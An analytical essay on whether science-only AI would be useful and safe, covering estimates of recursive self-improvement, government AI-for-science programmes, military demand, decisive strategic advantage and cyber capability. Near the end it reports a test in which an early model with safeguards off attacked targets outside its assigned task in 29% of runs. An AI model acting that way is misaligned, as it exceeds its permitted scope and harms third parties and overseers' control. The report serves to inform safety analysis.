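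Other features of AI research could make it one of the first jobs AI takes over. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so even an expensive system is worth using to replace them. Researchers can try many ideas and keep the few that work, which suits a system that is sometimes brilliant but often wrong. Few regulations apply, and AI companies know this work better than any other. These are good reasons to doubt that AI must automate ordinary office work first, but the research would still need computing power.

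### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether AI is already improving itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. That would happen if

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power developers need to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that efficiency triples each year while the inputs to AI research also roughly triple, so they set the return to research at 1. The effect of efficiency on ability is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The remaining factor must then be at least 1 / 6.5, or about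 0.15.

Each point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. A seven-point gain would then almost triple research output, and AI would provide the yearly increase that companies now have to buy.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at no more than about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly speed up engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that a more recent model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and people's work is only one input to research.

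The gain per point may have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the first 8 of those points had made researchers only 1.2 times as productive, the last 8 would have to account for the rest of the fourfold gain, or about 16% per point, just above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year, not threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing much faster, the return to research may be lower and the threshold higher.

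This calculation is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI abilities, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the estimate "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The speed of progress would not settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, for instance because the human researchers are very productive. Progress can also begin to feed on itself before anyone notices an acceleration. When companies share their improvements, the whole field can reach that point even if no single company does.

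Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that process's share would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect short-lived growth spurts of this kind, because AI is likely to improve the parts of its training that are easiest to test. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more agents and computing power will bring increasing repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

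### What a science-only system could accelerate

AI could improve rapidly at AI research without improving at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help developers find better algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and AI needs only the narrow ones to improve AI. They think progress is more likely to accelerate soon in work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics, and that this could bring new materials and solutions to old mathematical problems while progress in messier work remained slow.

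STEM AI would keep most of those subjects. A restricted system could write faster code for chips, look for better training algorithms and help to design new hardware without knowing much about people. If developers used it to improve another science-only system, they could test each new version on proofs and programs. Improving a general assistant would be harder, because somebody has to judge whether the assistant's answers are helpful. The restricted system would also need good judgment about what to try next, which general models still lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments.

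So a restricted system might well speed up AI research, but that would not give it the same effect on the economy. However clever it became, it would be adding more thinking to sciences held up by a lack of experiments, and the ceilings in the bottleneck example would still apply. To raise them, its owners would have to build many more laboratories and robots, which would take a great deal of other people's labour as well as the system's designs.

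A science-only developer would also have less revenue to reinvest, which would weaken another feedback loop. In the model used by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI can bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and data to improve the AI further. On their figures, the loop within AI research has at most about 0.6 of the strength it needs, so the economic loops would have to add the other 0.4. Public funding could replace the missing revenue, but only if the government kept increasing it as the system improved.

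A shortage of data could also limit automated research. Trammell and Korinek note that technology may depend on learning by doing, in which firms discover what works by producing and selling things. If so, even a very large number of brilliant virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for information from the rest of the economy. A general assistant collects some of that information while working in offices and shops, but a system kept away from most human activity would collect much less.

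Supporters of restricted AI would also have to decide whether it may do AI research. If they allow this, careless developers could use the discoveries too, which would bring us closer to the vulnerable world that Hubinger feared. Forbidding it would make the system safer but exclude the one field in which research alone has a reasonable chance of producing explosive growth.

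## What governments and militaries ask of AI

Governments already pay for research that no company could profit from, so they are the most likely buyers of a science-only AI. But they also run armies and large bureaucracies, which need other kinds of help, and they fear falling behind rival states. So far they have paid generously for AI in science, but none has asked for an AI restricted to science.

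### Public money for AI in science

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up research with AI. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), required the Department of Energy to build a shared platform to give scientists computing power, federal data, AI agents and "domain-specific foundation models", large models for particular fields. The priority fields were manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors, and a system that knew little about people could do useful work in all six.

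The programme's goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In Jones's growth model, doubling research would at first raise annual productivity growth only from 0.8% to 1.6%, so even if the programme fully succeeded, growth would be far from explosive.

Trump's order came with no money. More than 15 agencies had made commitments to the programme by July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). These commitments include datasets and research facilities as well as awards, so the $5 billion announced may not all be new spending. The Energy Department chose 278 projects in July. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply. Further awards in October brought the total to 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy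 Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

Companies have also contributed, mostly in kind. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI and smaller contributions from others, including Anthropic and Google.

Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft in November 2026 offered about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, told FedScoop that it was "limited by funding". He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting money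 from other research to pay for Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If a STEM AI cost $1 billion to train, as in the earlier example, the Senate's proposed funding would cover less than half of it.

Britain and the European Union are spending much less. The British government has set aside up to £137 million, about 7% of the £2 billion it plans to invest in AI between 2026 and 2030. The European Commission has started a "virtual institute" called RAISE, which will pool researchers, data and computing power from across the EU. Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) reports worries about RAISE's scale, speed and flexibility.

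### Specialist and general models

All three programmes support both specialist and general models.

| Programme | Money announced | Specialist AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | Over $5 billion from agencies and about $2.5 billion from companies | Models for single fields; an open science model in development | Commercial models through a shared gateway |
| AI for Science Strategy (UK) | Up to £137 million | Narrow tools, and new data for drug design | Work on safe access to general-purpose science tools |
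| RAISE (EU) | €107 million for the pilot | Foundation models for materials science | A network of laboratories working on more capable AI |

A researcher on the Genesis platform can choose a leading commercial model, generate an access key and start work without going through procurement. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a recorded demonstration in which the platform also offered simulation agents and data from the national laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory runs a similar service, which offers general language models from Google, Meta and OpenAI alongside models for specific fields (Jamison, 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*). Scientists use the service, for example, to predict disruptions in fusion experiments and to filter data from particle colliders.

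Donated access makes a restricted system harder to sell. A chemist on the platform may be able to use a general model for free, so a science-only system would have to be noticeably better, or the government would have to require it.

Genesis-Science-1, a planned model for scientific computing, is the closest thing to a state-backed STEM AI. Arcee AI (2026), a US company, will train it from scratch, and the national laboratories will supply data, software and experts to test it. The training tasks will imitate real research, in which a scientist may inherit an old program, a half-finished simulation and conflicting records. The model will have to decide which result to trust and what to try next. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments failed at these decisions.

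The company's announcement doesn't mention removing knowledge of people, and the training data may include experts' demonstrations and written comments, which would reveal how scientists think. Arcee AI will also release the model's weights, so laboratories can run it on their own computers and keep the same version for years. Anyone else could then train it on other subjects. The Energy Department was still collecting material for the model in August 2026 and planned to invite new contributions about every three months, according to *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026).

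The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) promises to use "general-purpose and specialist AI science tools". It includes specialist tools because materials science and drug discovery need measurements that general models lack, and it puts a lot of effort into producing new data. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) gives another reason for building European models, which is to depend less on foreign technology. A government with that motive might well pay for a model that private customers would not buy, but it would have no reason to make the model ignorant of people.

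These programmes can focus on science and still serve military purposes. The Pentagon or the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons takes part in eight of the 18 national challenges the White House listed for Genesis. One aims to shorten the time needed to design, test and certify parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. Another is about qualifying new materials for the nuclear arsenal. Both involve physics and engineering, and an AI with no knowledge of what people want could contribute a great deal to either.

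### What the Pentagon buys

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop AI agents for many kinds of national security work. The combined ceiling of $800 million is well below the sums promised to Genesis. Based on announced money alone, the US government appears to want AI for science more than for general help.

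That comparison is misleading because general AI is cheap per user and the Pentagon has very many users. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a service for about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. The service began with a version of Google's Gemini and later added models from xAI and OpenAI. More than a million people had used it within a few months. Google said Gemini could, for example, summarise policy handbooks, make compliance checklists and pick out the important terms in contracts. Apart from the subject of some documents, private employers buy AI for the same office work.

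Military work also depends on knowledge of people. Intelligence analysts try to work out what a foreign leader intends, and commanders try to predict how an enemy will react. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that US forces had used Claude, through the data company Palantir, during the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The report is evidence that the military uses general models in operations, but it did not establish what Claude contributed or whether it made much difference.

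Besides office help and research, militaries want autonomous systems. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for them, mostly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The software in a drone has to recognise objects, navigate and keep working when an enemy jams its signals. An engineering-only AI could help design all of that.

### The dispute over limits on use

A disagreement between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 tested how far a state would accept an AI supplier's restrictions. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow any lawful use. Pentagon officials said they did not plan either use but that a private company should not decide what the military could lawfully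 do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that the law did not yet address.

Anthropic kept its two limits, and on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for firms with ties to foreign rivals. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that night and said the deal included similar protections, partly through technical safeguards and references to existing law.

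Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. By the autumn, Anthropic's relations with other parts of the government had recovered somewhat. It signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September, and in October it was among the companies supporting Genesis.

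The dispute suggests that a state with a choice of suppliers will resist even two specific limits on its main AI system, and so would hardly accept one limited to science and mathematics. But the Pentagon was objecting to a supplier that kept a say over how the military used a capable system. That objection doesn't apply to a system that lacks an ability, just as buyers don't object that a weather model cannot write contracts. The Pentagon could buy a STEM AI for research and use general models for everything else.

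Anthropic's two limits also illustrate why restricting an AI's subject matter is a poor way to prevent the uses people fear. A STEM AI would be bad at mass surveillance, because interpreting people's messages requires knowing a lot about people. But it could still help build a fully autonomous weapon, which is mostly an engineering problem.

### China's adoption targets

China's government has made the spread of AI a national goal. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan sets a target penetration rate for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It aims for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035.

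The plan does not define penetration, so its targets are less precise than they look. A factory that uses an AI agent once a month might count the same as one that runs on agents. The plan's priorities are clearer, and science comes first. A science-only system could serve that field and parts of industry, but it would be of little use in consumption, welfare or government.

Government demand therefore looks much like private demand, except that governments spend more on science. But states also want to be stronger than their rivals, and the AI product most useful to a ministry's staff might not be the one that decides a contest between great powers.

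### Winning through a single lead

Hubinger's case for STEM AI depends mostly on its owners gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that would let one project dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). A leading project would need to gain a large advantage, turn it into something usable and act before its rivals caught up.

A small lead in AI could produce a much larger lead in weapons research. If one country is six months ahead in AI, and its AI makes weapons research ten times faster, then in those six months its scientists would make as much progress as they used to make in five years.

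Even a five-year lead may not be enough for a decisive advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not dominate the world. As late as 1948 it had only about 50 bombs, and its leaders were unsure these could defeat the Soviet Union and unwilling to start another world war. An AI could have designed better bombs, but it could not have ended the shortage of uranium and plutonium overnight or changed what the American public would accept. The example doesn't rule out a decisive advantage, but it suggests that a technological lead has to be enormous or very easy to use to provide one.

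Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, discuss a similar possibility in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They use "wonder weapon" for a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. Their example is an AI so good at breaking into enemy computers that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. Software can be copied almost at once, so this route avoids much of the delay over uranium and factories.

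Mitre and Predd argue that, except in rare cases such as nuclear weapons, an institution's ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being the first to invent it. They do not present wonder weapons as the most likely outcome, but they want governments to prepare for both patterns because nobody knows which one AI will follow.

If wonder weapons are possible, a science-only AI could meet a state's strategic needs even though it couldn't run an office, and a government might pay almost any price for it. For the same reason, it would be very dangerous in the hands of anyone willing to use what it discovered.

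### Winning by spreading a general technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues instead in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers have risen mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through their whole economies. The rival "leading sector" theory is that a country rises by dominating the fastest-growing new industries and keeping the profits while it has a near-monopoly.

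If leading sectors were decisive, a country should have gained its advantage early in an industry's life, through invention in a few industries. If Ding is right, the gains should have come decades after the first inventions, through adoption across many industries. He tests these predictions by tracing events in three industrial revolutions, and adds statistical evidence from more recent decades on how skills affect the adoption of computers.

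| Period | The usual leading-sector account | Ding's account |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's rise, 1780–1840 | Britain dominated cotton textiles | Iron machinery spread through many trades, helped by a large supply of skilled mechanics |
| The United States overtakes Britain, 1870–1914 | New industries such as chemicals and electrical equipment lifted the leaders | Americans spread machine tools and interchangeable parts further than others did |
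| Japan's challenge to the United States, 1960–2000 | Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and should have overtaken | Computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan did not overtake |

Japan is the most useful case because it never overtook the United States, although leading-sector theory predicts that it would. In the second case, Germany was ahead of the United States in much of chemistry, but the United States had more engineers with ordinary practical skills. Ding argues that this broad base of skill, which he calls skill infrastructure, matters more than having the best scientists.

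Ding relies on only three cases, and the countries differed in many other ways. Japan's property and share prices collapsed around 1990, for example, which would have slowed its growth however it used computers. He mainly explains economic power, which usually supports military power but does not decide every war. None of the technologies he studied could do research. An AI that greatly sped up the invention of its successors might shorten adoption, which took decades in the past, or give its owner a lead that rivals could never close.

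According to Ding's theory, a country that put all its effort into a science-only AI would repeat Germany's mistake. Its scientists would discover more, but other countries could read the papers, license the patents and perhaps use the results faster, as they can with AlphaFold's predictions. China's adoption targets fit this theory much better than the idea of a single decisive lead.

On this view, a science-only AI would still be useful. If it could design parts, materials and machines for most of manufacturing, it might itself count as a general-purpose technology, much as machine tools did. Using it this way would require many engineers who could write precise specifications. A general assistant would probably spread further, because it takes less skill to use and can also be used in offices, schools and hospitals.

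A cautious government can act on both theories by encouraging general AI throughout the economy and funding science in case a breakthrough proves decisive. The United States is doing roughly this.

### Cyber capability

Cyber capability is the hardest case for the view that technical subjects are the safe ones. Finding a flaw in a program and working out how to exploit it take programming and logic skills that a STEM AI would be expected to have. States value these skills highly for spying, sabotage and protecting their own networks.

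The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models on network ranges, simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a general model from Anthropic, was the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the institute estimated that the same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The range had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

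In September GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Roughly, a model at this level could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI limits the full capability to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that forces it to limit sales.

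Both models are general, so neither result proves that a restricted system would do as well. But the UK institute's tests measure technical work, and nothing suggests that knowledge of novels or office manners contributes much to it. A restricted system that could program equally well would probably have most of the same ability.

An AI that knew nothing about people would be unsuited to some kinds of cyberattack. Criminals often get into a network by tricking an employee into giving up a password, and the AI would write poor deceptive messages. About 60% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 data breach report involved a person in some way, through deception or simple error. A purely technical attacker could still attempt the kinds of breach that make up the other 40%, and a human partner could supply the deception.

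An attack doesn't always require a malicious user either. The UK institute also tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the model could carry them out without persuading anyone.

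Developers could leave cybersecurity out of the permitted subjects, but the boundary would be hard to draw. To help an engineer secure a program, a system must be able to recognise how someone might break it. Excluding all programming would be safer, but a restricted system would then lose the largest market it might win and much of its scientific use. Genesis-Science-1, for example, is meant to modernise old scientific software.

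A STEM AI that can still program could therefore be very valuable to a military, and could do serious harm, even if it didn't understand people. Its owners would have to protect it from theft, decide who could use it and monitor what it did, much as OpenAI has to with GPT-6 Astra.
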